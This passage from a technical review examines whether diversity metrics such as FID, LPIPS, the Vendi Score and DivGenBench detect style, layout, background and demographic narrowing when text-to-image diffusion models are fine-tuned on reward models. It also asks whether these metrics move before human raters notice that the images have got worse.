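An example from ordinary training, without a reward, shows how completely FID can miss a loss of variety. In *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy*, Koddenbrock, Rapp and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to produce microscope images of microtubules, thin filaments inside cells. The model receives a mask showing where the filaments should be and fills in the texture and colour. The researchers used DINOv2 features to compare its images with real recordings. They measured realism by the average similarity between each generated image and its ten nearest real ones, and variety by the average similarity among the generated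 images, with lower similarity meaning more variety.

In experiments by Koddenbrock and colleagues, realism rose quickly and then levelled off. Variety improved at first, as blurry images gave way to recognizable filaments, but collapsed late in training as the images converged on a fixed colour palette. Three checkpoints from one run had realism scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98, although only the middle one produced realistic and varied images. The pattern recurred in all eight training configurations. Fréchet and kernel distances in DINOv2 features were largely insensitive to the late collapse.

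The researchers chose a checkpoint by combining realism, variety and colour. Its images had an average similarity of 0.89, close to the 0.88 of real recordings. Eleven experts who saw its images next to real ones picked out the real one 50.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The choice was not clear-cut, because this checkpoint ranked second out of 200 after they removed training images from the reference set. The last checkpoint's images were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.93, but their Fréchet distance from real images was 0.07, half the chosen checkpoint's 0.14. A developer who selected by Fréchet distance would have preferred the less varied model.

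The Fréchet distance can fall even as the images become less varied, because lost variety may add little to it. For feature vectors of length 1, the total variance is about 1 minus the average similarity, which gives 0.12 for the real images and 0.07 for the last checkpoint. If the Fréchet distance uses the same vectors and the variance shrinks equally in every direction, the missing variety adds only (√0.12 − √0.07)², or about 0.007. The Fréchet distance was 0.07 lower at the last checkpoint than at the chosen one, a drop about ten times that size, so improvements elsewhere, perhaps in the average image, outweighed the lost variety.

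When the base model is the reference, reward fine-tuning usually moves the average image away from it, so FID is more likely to rise than to fall. That rise may still mostly reflect the change of style. In the microtubule model, by contrast, the Vendi Score and the average similarity between images were almost perfectly correlated at every stage of training (at least 0.97 in absolute value). The researchers could have used either diversity metric to detect this collapse about equally well, but a distance from real images would not have been a substitute.

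## Do the metrics detect a style that spreads across different prompts?

The microtubule model made only one kind of picture, so its fixed colour palette showed up directly in the similarity among its images. A text-to-image model handles many kinds of prompts, and it may still draw dogs in different poses while giving dogs, castles and portraits the same glossy lighting. Whether a metric detects this loss of stylistic variety depends on which images it compares.

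### Why one look can reach every prompt

A reward model can give higher scores to a certain look whatever the prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues) points out that the LAION aesthetic score, a common training reward, depends on the image alone. Preference rewards also depend on the prompt, but sometimes not enough. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that HPS-v2.1, a preference reward, gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered image made for a prompt that asked for minimalism. In the same paper, adding the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image lowered the image's score.

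Suppose a glossy finish adds 0.03 to the reward for any prompt. At β = 0.01, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of a glossy image by e³, or about 20. If the base model makes glossy images 10%, 30% and 50% of the time for three prompts, the fine-tuned model makes them 69%, 90% and 95% of the time. If pose doesn't affect the reward and is unrelated to finish, the images for each prompt keep their full range of poses.

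A metric computed on one prompt at a time gives mixed results here. Variety in finish has increased for the prompt that went from 10% to 69%, because glossy and matte images are now more evenly mixed, but it has decreased for the other two. If each prompt names its own style, so that the base model already used one finish per prompt, variety in finish within a prompt cannot decrease.

### Same-prompt pairs and all pairs

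In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured variety within and across prompts. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 animal prompts and generated 32 images for each. Their LPIPS-P metric is the average LPIPS distance between images made from the same prompt, and LPIPS-A is the average distance between all images, regardless of prompt.

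The pooled variance of the image features is the sum of the variance within prompts, W, and the variance between prompts, B. The average squared distance between two images is 2W if they come from the same prompt and about 2(W + B) if they are drawn from the whole pool. The next table applies this to a single feature and many prompts, and adds the Fréchet distance from the base model, computed on the pooled images.

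| Fine-tuned model | W | B | Same-prompt pairs | All pairs | Pooled Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Each prompt always gives its average image | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Each prompt always gives one of its ordinary images | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Prompts keep their variety but converge on one look | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Every image gains the same gloss | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

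The all-pairs distance falls from 10 to 6 whether images for the same prompt become less varied or images for different prompts converge on one look. It does not fall when each prompt yields only one ordinary image, because those images keep the details that distinguish them from images for other prompts. A developer who logs both distances can tell these cases apart, since half the difference between the distances is B. Neither distance detects the uniform gloss in the last row, which requires a comparison with the base model.

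In practice, almost all the image pairs that LPIPS-A compares come from different prompts. The 1,280 images in the evaluation by Lee and colleagues form 818,560 pairs, and only 2.4% of them share a prompt. The table shows some of their results with the LAION aesthetic score as the reward. DAV is their method, which alternates between searching for varied high-reward images and training on them.

| Model | Aesthetic score | LPIPS-A | ImageReward |
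|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO, 100 epochs | 6.08 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| DDPO, 200 epochs | 6.44 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| DDPO, 300 epochs | 6.70 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| DDPO, 400 epochs | 6.84 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| DDPO, 500 epochs | 6.82 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| DDPO with KL penalty, 400 epochs | 6.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DRaFT with KL penalty, 2,000 epochs | 6.78 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| DAV with KL penalty, 100 epochs | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

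Same-prompt pairs can explain only about 0.02 of DDPO's drop in LPIPS-A from 0.65 to 0.48, so images of different animals must have grown more alike. The images could have taken on a shared look, or the images of each animal could have become less varied. LPIPS-P would help distinguish these explanations, but the tables include only LPIPS-A. The sample images suggest that a shared look played a part, because the backgrounds from DDPO and DRaFT are repetitive. All the prompts name animals, so the results don't show whether the same look would appear in images of buildings or landscapes.

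The KL penalty did not prevent this change in DDPO. LPIPS-A was 0.47 at an aesthetic score of 6.93 with the penalty, and 0.48 at 6.84 without it. A high LPIPS-A is weak evidence that the images are still good. DRaFT and DAV with penalties have almost the same LPIPS-A, but their ImageReward scores are 0.23 and 1.13.

DreamSim diversity compares only images made from the same prompt, so the falls described in the previous section do not show whether images from different prompts also came to share a style. The DRIFT paper's pooled Vendi Scores, like LPIPS-A, mix narrowing within prompts with narrowing across prompts.

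### A benchmark that names the style

Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to test whether a model's outputs narrow across prompts. Its 3,200 prompts fall into four groups of 800. Each prompt names the attribute under test, so a model with a full range should change that attribute from one prompt to the next.

| Group | What the prompts name | Score | Images compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Age, ethnicity, gender and one of 40 features, such as arched eyebrows | Identity Divergence Score (IDS), lower is more varied | Faces from all prompts |
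| Style | One of 27 painting styles | Artistic Style Coverage (ASC) | All prompts |
| Layout | Two to five objects of one of 80 kinds | Spatial Dispersion Index (SDI) | Same prompt only |
| Tone | One of 18 keywords for saturation, contrast or brightness | Photographic Variance Score (PVS) | All prompts |

IDS uses ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to turn each face into a vector of 512 numbers. The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of faces.

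ASC uses CSD, an encoder of artistic style, to match each generated painting to the nearest real painting in the WikiArt collection. It counts how many different real paintings are matched, then estimates how many would be matched with unlimited samples. If every painting the model can match is equally likely to be matched, 1,000 generated images that match 632 different paintings give an estimate of about 1,000, while 1,000 images that match only 100 give an estimate of about 100. ASC then divides this estimate by one calculated the same way for a separate set of real paintings.

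SDI uses the object detector Grounding DINO to draw a box around each object. For two images from the same prompt, an algorithm pairs up the boxes to maximize their total overlap. The overlap of two boxes is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. The similarity of the two layouts is the total overlap divided by the larger of the two object counts. SDI is 1 minus the average similarity.

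PVS does not use a neural network. It is calculated from each image's average saturation, average brightness and contrast (the standard deviation of its grey values). PVS is the sum of the standard deviations of these three quantities across the whole set of images.

Chen and colleagues applied the benchmark to the generator FLUX.1-dev and several fine-tuned versions. DanceGRPO is another adaptation of GRPO to image generation. SRPO trains for only 20 steps. D²-Align, Chen and colleagues' own method, adjusts the reward model's text features to counteract its bias towards glossy images. Two rows show models also trained on the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

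| Model | HPS-v2.1 reward | IDS (lower is more varied) | ASC | SDI | PVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, base | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO, with CLIP reward | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
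| Flow-GRPO, with CLIP reward | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |

Under Flow-GRPO, the reward rose by 18%, while style coverage fell by 75% and variation in tone by 59%. Layout diversity within a prompt fell by 31%. The metrics use different scales, so these percentages don't prove that style lost more diversity than layout, but the drops in style and tone do show large losses across prompts. DanceGRPO reached nearly the same reward with three times the style coverage, so Flow-GRPO lost more style coverage than was necessary for a reward near that level.

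Diversity can also fall in one attribute but not in another. Flow-GRPO with the CLIP reward produced faces about as varied as the base model's, but its style coverage was 26% lower, so a score for faces alone would not have shown the loss.

### What DivGenBench mixes together

The benchmark and D²-Align, which has the best diversity scores in it, come from the same paper, so the comparison is not neutral. The methods also reached different rewards. SRPO's reward was lower than the base model's, so its high diversity scores are weak evidence of how it would behave under strong optimization. Chen and colleagues took their Flow-GRPO settings from a configuration meant for a different reward, PickScore, and they do not report how much results vary between training runs.

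The fairest comparison in the table is probably between D²-Align and Flow-GRPO with the CLIP reward, since both have an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.343. D²-Align does better on all four measures, although the two trained on different rewards. Adding D²-Align's correction to DanceGRPO gave less convincing results. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205, but the reward fell from 0.361 to 0.319, erasing most of DanceGRPO's gain over the base model.

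A harder problem is that DivGenBench's prompts specify what the image should look like, so its scores don't separate a narrowed style from a failure to follow instructions. A model that returns a glossy photograph when asked for a Rococo painting shows both. A model could also score well on ASC by ignoring the keywords and painting in random styles, because ASC doesn't measure whether the Rococo prompt produced a Rococo painting.

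Other results suggest that Flow-GRPO had become worse at following instructions in general. Its score on GenEval, which does not test style, fell from the base model's 0.663 to 0.517. With the CLIP reward, the score fell only to 0.636, and the losses shrank to 26% for style coverage and 23% for tone. Weaker instruction-following may therefore explain much of the original loss, though probably not all of it. The losses may also have been smaller with CLIP partly because that run reached a lower reward.

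Prompts that leave the style open would help to distinguish a narrower default style from a failure to follow style instructions. If the base model generates photographs, drawings and paintings for "a bowl of soup", and the fine-tuned model always generates the same glossy photograph, fine-tuning has narrowed the default style, but the images still match the prompt. A classifier that checks for the requested style when a prompt names one would measure instruction-following separately.

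SDI also rises when images differ only in how many objects they contain. Suppose one image shows three boats and another shows the same three in the same places, plus two more. Their similarity is 3/5, so the pair adds 0.4 to the average even though no boat has moved. A model that draws inconsistent numbers of objects therefore seems more varied. Chen and colleagues show examples in which the baseline methods drew the wrong number of objects, so the fall in SDI may understate how repetitive the baselines' layouts became.

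### Plain backgrounds

Rule-based rewards score something a program can check, such as file size, the number of objects or the spelling of a word. A reward that ignores the background does nothing to preserve it, and some rules reward removing it. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a compressibility reward, which is higher for smaller image files. Images from their method, DAV with a KL penalty, kept only the core parts of the animals, while DDPO's images still had background texture. They present this as a success for DAV, since plain backgrounds make image files smaller. A loss of background variety is therefore a sign of optimization, but it is overoptimization only if someone wanted the backgrounds kept.

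The same pressure may exist under GenEval and OCR rewards, because objects and text are easier to detect against a plain wall and neither reward increases for a richer scene. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, explain how a model trained on such rewards can drift far enough to exploit them. Many fast training methods compare the current model with a reference that they regularly update towards it. If they update the reference too quickly, each step looks small while the total distance keeps growing. Zhu and colleagues add a penalty for distance from the original pretrained model and check for reward hacking with preference scores not used in training. Those scores measure appeal, so they could stay high even if every background turned white. Their account of drift does not establish whether GenEval or OCR training actually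 produces plain backgrounds.

LPIPS should respond strongly to plain backgrounds because it compares images position by position. If the background fills 70% of the frame and is blank in every image, those positions contribute almost nothing to the distance, so both LPIPS-A and LPIPS-P would fall. CLIP distances may fall less, since Stein and colleagues found that CLIP concentrates on a few main objects. The Vendi Score may not fall at all, as it rose when Barceló and colleagues trained their face generator to produce small files.

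None of these metrics can show that the background is the cause. A direct test would mask out the subject and measure the remaining texture. A colour measure in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) could also help. It divides each pixel among seven categories, such as red, warm and bright achromatic (white or light grey), and averages the values over the image to give a score for each category. For each prompt, it takes the highest score any of 12 images reaches in each category, then averages these scores over categories and prompts. If white fills at least 70% of every image, no other category can score above 0.3.

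The base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, scored 0.236 on this measure. Ordinary GRPO scored 0.227, even though its reward was the same colour scores multiplied by PickScore. GRPO rewarded each image separately, so the training did not encourage different colours in different images.

DivGenBench is poorly suited to detecting this change because some of its layout prompts ask for a white background or a large white table, and SDI measures only the boxes around objects.

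### Who appears in the pictures

Rewards can also narrow the range of people a model depicts. Abdel Magid and colleagues studied this by keeping three fast generators frozen and adjusting the starting noise of each image to raise its reward. The prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", mentioned no race or gender. They searched for starting noise that would produce a person from a chosen group, then recorded how the person's appearance changed.

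To classify perceived race and gender, they compared each image's CLIP features with the average features of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects self-reported their race and gender. The table shows how many images of each group the classifier labelled as White after optimization. The last row is a control that only adds fine detail and was not trained on data.

| Reward | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | Average |
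|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| ImageReward | 84% | 81% | 64% | 76% |
| CLIP | 40% | 33% | 36% | 36% |
| PickScore | 31% | 8% | 24% | 21% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 16% | 6% | 39% | 20% |
| Fine detail only | 15% | 10% | 33% | 20% |

PickScore and the aesthetic score are close to the control, so their figures may reflect the generators or classifier errors. HPS and ImageReward are far above it. When the researchers lowered the HPS score instead of raising it, the average was only 25%, further evidence that the reward caused the change. In sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in race and gender, HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest, even for prompts such as "dishonest". Like the preference for gloss, this one does not depend on the prompt.

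The classifier relies on CLIP features, and HPS is itself a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so optimization could move an image's CLIP features towards the White average by more than a viewer would notice. Fine-tuning on HPS would probably push in the same direction, but the size of the effect is unknown because fine-tuning changes the whole model, often under a KL penalty, rather than the noise behind one image.

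Onoda and colleagues use a Fairness Score for the mix of groups in a set. With D groups whose shares are p₁ to p_D, it is

F = 1 − Σ|p_d − 1/D| / (2(1 − 1/D))

F is 1 if all groups are equally common and 0 if only one appears. In the HPS experiment, the share of images labelled White rose from 62% to about 95%, so F fell from 0.50 to 0.07. The researchers' search produced the starting mix, so these values illustrate how the score behaves and don't describe what a typical user would see.

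This score also pools the prompts, so it can miss a complete lack of variety within each one. Suppose each of five occupation prompts always produces images of a single group, and that group is different for each prompt. The five groups have equal pooled shares, so F is 1, even though every occupation is shown as a stereotype. Onoda and colleagues therefore also measure how often a small batch of images for one prompt includes each group. If a group has probability q, it appears at least once in M images with probability 1 − (1 − q)^M. For 12 images, raising q from 0.01 to 0.11 raises that probability from 11% to 75%.

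Training with a reward designed to cover every group raised the score F by 0.22 to 0.36 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 on FLUX.1-dev. F therefore responds to training, but the experiment doesn't measure how much an ordinary preference reward would lower it.

### General metrics and purpose-built detectors

A general metric detects a loss of variation in an attribute only if that attribute accounts for enough of the variation in the metric's features. Suppose perceived race accounts for 2% of the variance among a model's portraits. If that variation disappears and nothing else changes, the average squared distance falls by 2%. Passaro and colleagues found a standard deviation of 13% between training runs with the same settings, so nobody would notice a 2% drop. A classifier that labels 200 images has a sampling error of only about 3 percentage points, so a rise from 62%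 to 95% would be obvious.

The table shows which measures should detect each kind of narrowing. Chen and colleagues measured diversity only with a user study and their own four scores, so the entries for general metrics are based on how those metrics work, not on a direct comparison.

| Narrowing | General metrics | Purpose-built detector |
|---|---|---|
| One glossy finish or tone | Pooled distance from the base model, and B if prompts used to differ in tone | PVS can confirm a loss of tonal range |
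| One painting style despite named styles | B in features that respond to style | ASC, plus a check that each style matches its prompt |
| Repeated layout for one prompt | LPIPS-P or DreamSim diversity | SDI can confirm the cause |
| Plain backgrounds | LPIPS-A and LPIPS-P | A background mask is needed to identify the cause |
| The same face across prompts | Unreliable, especially with Inception features | Face recognition, as in IDS |
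| Fewer demographic groups | Unreliable | A classifier, with results for each prompt |

PVS can also miss a change in finish. If every image becomes glossier by the same amount, average saturation may rise without its spread falling, so developers should also record the averages.

Purpose-built detectors measure only the changes their developers chose to look for. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimizing for PickScore caused no more convergence on White faces than the control did, so a check of racial composition would not have detected a problem. But in their separate test with prompts that named the person's demographic group, optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

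## Do the metrics move before human raters notice degradation?

Published evidence doesn't settle whether diversity metrics fall before people notice that a model's images have got worse. A literature search found no study that collected human ratings and measured diversity on successive checkpoints of the same training run. Existing user studies compare finished models, and they differ in whether raters saw single images or several from the same model.

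The answer also depends on what counts as degradation. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse or see undesirable visual patterns. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a weaker test, which requires only that scores rise without a matching improvement in perceptual quality. Suppose reward scores keep rising while people's ratings rise, stay level for 100 steps and then fall. A diversity metric that moved while ratings were level would be late under the weaker test and early under the stricter one.

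### What raters can see

Many preference studies show raters one image per model, alone or next to an image from another model. Raters can then notice an extra leg or garish colours, but to notice repetition they need to see several images from the same model and prompt, usually side by side.

Raters can notice some faults only when they see several images together. Sorokin and colleagues found that one of their fine-tuned models added spots of light to its backgrounds. A spot can pass for a lighting choice in one image, but it looks like a fault when it appears in every image of a row. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a model that drifted towards anime whenever the prompt didn't ask for realism. An anime image is acceptable for the prompt "a harbour", so raters would need to see images from several prompts to notice the drift. The same model sometimes added people that the prompt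 hadn't asked for, which a rater can spot in a single image shown with its prompt.

A mild loss of diversity is hard to see even in a row of images. If a model makes m equally common kinds of image, a row of n images contains m(1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ) different kinds on average.

| Kinds the model makes | Kinds in 1 image | In a row of 4 | In a row of 8 | In a row of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
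| 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the model goes from producing ten kinds of image to five, a row of four images shows only half a kind fewer on average, while a row of 16 shows more than three fewer. Passaro and colleagues compute their metrics on 64 images per prompt. A metric based on that many images can change after a loss that nobody could see in a row of four, regardless of how well the metric matches human perception.

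*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) showed that raters also need to know what to look for. Its image sets varied in an attribute, such as the material of a chair, in the objects while the attribute stayed the same, or in both. Raters compared two sets and said which was more diverse, that they were equal, or that they couldn't tell. The correct answer depended only on how much the attribute varied.

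When the question didn't name the attribute, raters were right in 30.0% of comparisons between sets of four images and 26.7% between sets of eight, roughly the rate of guessing. Naming it raised these figures to 82.5% and 53.3%. Accuracy on sets of eight rose further, to 77.9%, when raters were asked to count the different versions before comparing the sets. So larger sets contain more information, but raters need help to use it.

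The low figures understate how much people can notice in a row of images from one prompt. Raters were marked wrong if they preferred a set of varied objects to a set of chairs in varied materials, although the objects did vary. This confusion is less likely with images from one prompt, which usually show the same subject. In the full study, which used the counting step, raters agreed closely with one another. The Vendi Score, even with a well-chosen encoder, agreed with them only about 65% of the time, so an early move in that metric may not reflect a change that people would later see.

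### A narrower model with similar appeal

Sorokin and colleagues come closest to showing that variety falls first. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the preference reward HPS-v2.1 with ReFL, a method that generates an image and passes the reward's gradient back through only the last denoising step. During training they tracked three measures besides the reward: DINO diversity (the average cosine distance between DINO features of images from the same prompt), FID, and the log version of the spectral covariance distance. All three got worse as the reward rose. The researchers themselves judged that sample images became more appealing during the same run, even as the faces grew more alike.

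These curves compare the diversity metrics with the training reward, which would rise whether or not people liked the images. A second experiment used a separate predictor of human preference, MPS. The researchers ran the base model for the first steps of generation and the fine-tuned model for the rest, and tried nine switching points. When the fine-tuned model ran for more of the steps, the images generally scored higher on MPS and varied less. However, the experiment changed how one finished model was used, not how long it was trained.

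The paper also includes a user study, with 20 participants and 4,800 votes, that compares ReFL with ImageReFL. ImageReFL, the paper's own method, trains on partly noised real images and leaves the early steps of generation to the base model. Participants saw two rows of images for the same caption, in random order. They chose which row was more diverse, which fitted the text better and which was more visually appealing, or answered "no preference". Three people judged each pair of rows.

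The table gives the share of votes that ImageReFL won, next to the difference in DINO diversity from the paper's main evaluation.

| Generator and reward | ReFL's DINO diversity relative to ImageReFL's | ImageReFL's votes: diversity | Fit to text | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, HPS-v2.1 | 22% lower | 74.0% | 51.8% | 45.9% |
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 17% lower | 74.1% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
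| SDXL, HPS-v2.1 | 28% lower | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.3% |
| SDXL, PickScore | 41% lower | 77.3% | 60.8% | 68.8% |

In the first row of the table, participants saw that the ReFL model's images were more alike but didn't clearly find them less attractive. A developer tracking DINO diversity would have had a signal that the appeal of single images did not yet provide. In the other three settings, the ReFL model lost on both diversity and attractiveness, so either could have declined first.

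The 45.9% figure is consistent with a tie, so it doesn't show that people preferred the narrower model. If the votes were spread evenly over the four settings and three questions, each percentage is based on about 400 votes, and the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points if those votes were independent. The actual error is larger because three people judged the same rows, and larger still if some of the votes went to a third method that the study also covered. The paper also doesn't explain how it counted "no preference" votes. If they counted against ImageReFL, it could even have received more votes than the narrower model.

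Participants judged the attractiveness of whole rows and were instructed to consider "overall presentation", so a row of near-copies may have lost votes simply because it was dull. In the three settings where ReFL lost, the votes cannot show whether people disliked the individual images or the repetition. The first setting is more convincing because ReFL roughly tied on attractiveness despite any such penalty.

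The size of the diversity gap didn't predict attractiveness. The gap was larger in the first setting than in the second, but ReFL lost heavily on attractiveness only in the second. ImageReward, which neither method trained on, matched the votes better than the diversity gap did. The two methods' ImageReward scores differed by 0.015 in the first setting, less than the reported error of 0.018, while ImageReFL led by 0.04 to 0.08 in the others. Four settings are too few to establish a rule, but they don't support using the size of a diversity loss to estimate how much the quality of individual images has dropped.

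The main limitation is that the study compared two finished models, ReFL after 20 epochs of training and ImageReFL after 40. ReFL may have produced its most attractive images at epoch 5 and declined since, or it may still have been improving at epoch 20, and either could result in a tie with ImageReFL. Only a comparison with ReFL's own earlier checkpoints would show which happened.

### Single images and sets from the same models

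Chen and colleagues ran two user studies on the same five models, one with single images and one with sets. In the first, which used 100 prompts, 20 evaluators saw one image from each model for the same prompt and seed and picked the best. The researchers' own method, D²-Align, received 48.2% of the overall votes, compared with the 20% expected by chance. It also received 61.7% of the votes for detail, followed by SRPO with 16.5%. The base model FLUX, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO shared the remaining 21.8%.

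The detail scores count votes for a single winner, so a model that everyone ranks second gets none. They therefore can't establish whether the two GRPO models' individual images had become worse than the base model's. That comparison matters most for judging whether the metrics moved before raters noticed degradation, because those two models lost the most variety.

In the second study, each set contained images from prompts that named different identities, styles, layouts or tones. Twenty evaluators chose the model that best reflected the requested diversity and avoided repetition. For tone, Flow-GRPO received 7.7% of the votes and DanceGRPO 10.3%, compared with 26.7% for the base model. For style, Flow-GRPO received 8.6% and the base model 18.2%. If the five shares add up to 100%, the votes for tone and style rank all five models in the same order as the corresponding DivGenBench scores.

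So people notice narrowing across prompts once it is large. Flow-GRPO had lost more than half its variation in tone by the end of training, and the study doesn't show how small a loss people would have noticed. Like the DivGenBench scores, the question also mixed repetition with failure to follow the prompt. Still, the pair of displays suits the problem. Repeating both studies at steps 50, 100, 200 and 300 of the GRPO runs, with the base model as the opponent in the single-image test, would give a first estimate of whether the metrics move before raters notice degradation.

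In an earlier study, *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), annotators saw sets of four images per prompt, so repetition was visible, but they judged only how well the images matched the prompt and how good they looked. The study used an older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, but it shows how much the point at which raters notice degradation can depend on what they are asked to judge.

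Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, TIA2, in which three people labelled each of 27,500 images as a good or bad match for its prompt. They used it to develop TextNorm, a corrected reward that scores an image against its real prompt and against similar but wrong prompts, such as "three dogs" instead of "two dogs". The reward stays high only if the image scores clearly better against the real prompt.

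Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator with TextNorm and with existing rewards, and three annotators compared 60 sets of images. With supervised fine-tuning, TextNorm won about twice as often on matching the prompt, at similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, its advantage on matching was larger, but image quality suffered. Annotators who judged only the match would have reported an improvement and missed the loss of quality. Kim and colleagues suspect that quality suffered because the people who labelled TIA2 had mostly considered the match.

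The annotators saw only one checkpoint per reward. The researchers chose the checkpoint where the number of images that outscored the base model's on that same reward first reached its maximum. If the reward has blind spots, that checkpoint can come well after the images began to get worse.

Kim and colleagues did increase the optimization pressure in stages, without any training. For each prompt, they generated 16, 64 or 256 images with the base model and kept the one with the highest reward. When the reward came from BLIP-2, a network that matches images with text, the chosen images got worse as the pool grew. Selection alone made individual images worse, while the generator's output stayed just as varied as before.

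### Damage without a loss of variety

Diversity metrics can also miss damage that is obvious in a single image. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, with four reward settings:

- HPS, a preference reward
- Grounding DINO, which checks for the requested objects
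- ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Under every setting they found misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head.

Diversity metrics are not designed to detect such faults because they measure how much the images differ from one another. If fine-tuning gives every dog a fifth leg but leaves the breeds, poses and settings as varied as before, the pairwise distance and the Vendi Score barely change. If the defects vary from image to image, measured diversity can even rise, as with other broken images. The distance from the base model may grow, but a harmless change of style can also increase it.

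Hong and colleagues also observed a loss of variety, with simpler scenes centred on objects when they trained with Grounding DINO or ORM. They tracked learned scores over about 3,000 training steps, and with HPS as the reward, those scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Without a diversity curve for the same steps, it is unclear whether the loss of variety or the distortions came first.

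The evidence is also stronger that fine-tuning failed to remove the distortions than that it caused them. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model to detect unrealistic artifacts in images. Its scores did not meaningfully improve during training with any existing reward. But on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the images, the smaller version of Janus-Pro's realism score rose from 0.355 to between 0.41 and 0.48 across all four settings.

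The evidence of damage is clearer for the larger version. Training with HPS raised its aesthetic rating on WISE from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered its realism from 0.547 to 0.475. Training with Grounding DINO also lowered realism, to 0.517, while the other two settings raised it slightly. GPT-4o produced these ratings, so they don't show when people would have noticed the damage.

People did label the images in a separate test of the reward models. Each of the 202 pairs had one image with artifacts and one without. The table shows how often each score was higher for the clean image.

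| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Damaged image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance, and the aesthetic score tended to be higher for the damaged images. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly gave both images the same score, because a bear can be recognizable even if its limbs are wrong. A training reward with this weakness can keep rising while defects spread. ArtifactReward did best, but it had been tuned on about 200 labelled images of this kind.

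### Learned scores in place of raters

*Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* describes collecting human feedback during training as impractical, which may explain why nobody seems to have published human ratings of successive checkpoints. But researchers can save the checkpoints and have people rate their images after training.

Several papers instead track a run with a learned score or the researchers' own visual inspection. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that image quality collapsed at around step 160 of a run, with severe oversaturation, while the HPSv2 reward kept rising. This shows when the damage became visible, but establishing whether diversity fell first would require measuring it at the same steps. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* checked a different training reward against PickScore. The two rose together early in training, but PickScore later stalled or fell.

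Some runs described in earlier sections were evaluated with both a diversity metric and a preference score that was not the reward. In the DDPO run on animal prompts by Lee and colleagues, the average perceptual distance between all images had dropped slightly by epoch 100, while ImageReward had risen. By epoch 200, both were below their starting values. Diversity may have started to fall first, but the early drop was small enough to be noise, and 100 epochs is a long gap between measurements.

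In the GenEval runs by Passaro and colleagues, a diversity alarm at step 30 would have come before ImageReward levelled off, but predicted preference did not fall afterwards.

Comparing a diversity metric with a learned score instead of human raters may also exaggerate how early the metric moves. Learned scores rate one image at a time, so repetition across images doesn't affect them. They also miss defects within an image. ImageReward, the best of the existing scores in the test by Hong and colleagues, gave the damaged image the higher score in 62 of 202 pairs. If a score responds to defects later than people do, a diversity metric may move before the score but after people have noticed the defects.

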